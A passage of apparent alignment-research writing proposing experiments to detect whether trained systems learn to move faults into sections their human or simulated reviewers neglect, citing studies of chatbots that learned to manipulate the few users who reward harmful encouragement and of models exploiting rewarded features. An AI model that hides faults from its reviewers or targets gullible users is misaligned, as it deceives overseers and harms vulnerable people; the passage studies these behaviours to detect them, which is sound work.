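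Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the system had learned nothing. In the experiments on activation differences, mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the readable trace, although the models could often still learn what the training was meant to teach. Chen and colleagues' test also missed a third or more of the models that had seen the documents. Researchers would therefore need to deliberately tell some systems about the blind spot and check that their methods can detect that knowledge.

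None of the outcomes in the table would show that a system understands it has a reader, since selection alone could move faults into a neglected section. To look for more than a habit, researchers could train some systems with all eight readers, showing them a few of the current reader's past verdicts before each task. They could then introduce a ninth reader with a new kind of blind spot, without further training. If the faults moved to where that reader looks least, the system would be using information about readers. This resembles the experiment that gave copies of o3 contrasting beliefs about their grader, but the system would not need to understand language.

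Language models can learn to treat readers differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbots learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved well with the others. But the chatbots had already been trained on a great deal of text about gullible people, whereas a restricted system would have only verdicts from which to learn how its readers differ.

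### Repeating the test with a fixed vocabulary

Researchers could repeat the test with systems that write in a fixed vocabulary and earn rewards for short descriptions. If all the systems used the same vocabulary, their training would have no connection to the assigned readers and the investigator could only guess. Results better than chance would point to a mistake in the set-up, such as verdicts leaking into the training data.

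A more informative version would let the vocabulary depend on the reader. A program standing in for the designers would choose 64 blocks from the catalogue of 1,024, knowing in general terms what its reader can follow but not which faults the reader misses. In a further set of systems, the program would also revise the vocabulary after each round of misreadings. If the investigator could identify the blind spot only after revisions, that would support writing the vocabulary once and not revising it. If the investigator could already identify the blind spot from the first version, the vocabulary's main advantage over a learned reader model would be much smaller than it appears.

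The comparison would be fair only if the documents were about equally readable, because it is easy to write a vocabulary that reveals nothing if it doesn't have to help readers. Training would also have to run long enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model could produce one of the rewarded features, a strict output format, only 66% of the time when asked, and it exploited that feature much more slowly than the others. A strict vocabulary might likewise delay the exploitation of a blind spot without preventing it, and a short experiment would then make the vocabulary look safer than it is.

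Simulated readers are much simpler than engineers, so a positive result would show that information can pass through training, but not how much information real verdicts contain. Researchers could partly address this by randomising the working conditions of real engineers. Some groups might get twenty minutes per document and others forty, or some might be told to read the appendices last. An investigator could then try to identify from each system which group had judged its designs. This would measure how well some procedure facts and reading habits pass through training. It could not measure what a system learns about limits that all the engineers share, because there is no comparison group without those limits.
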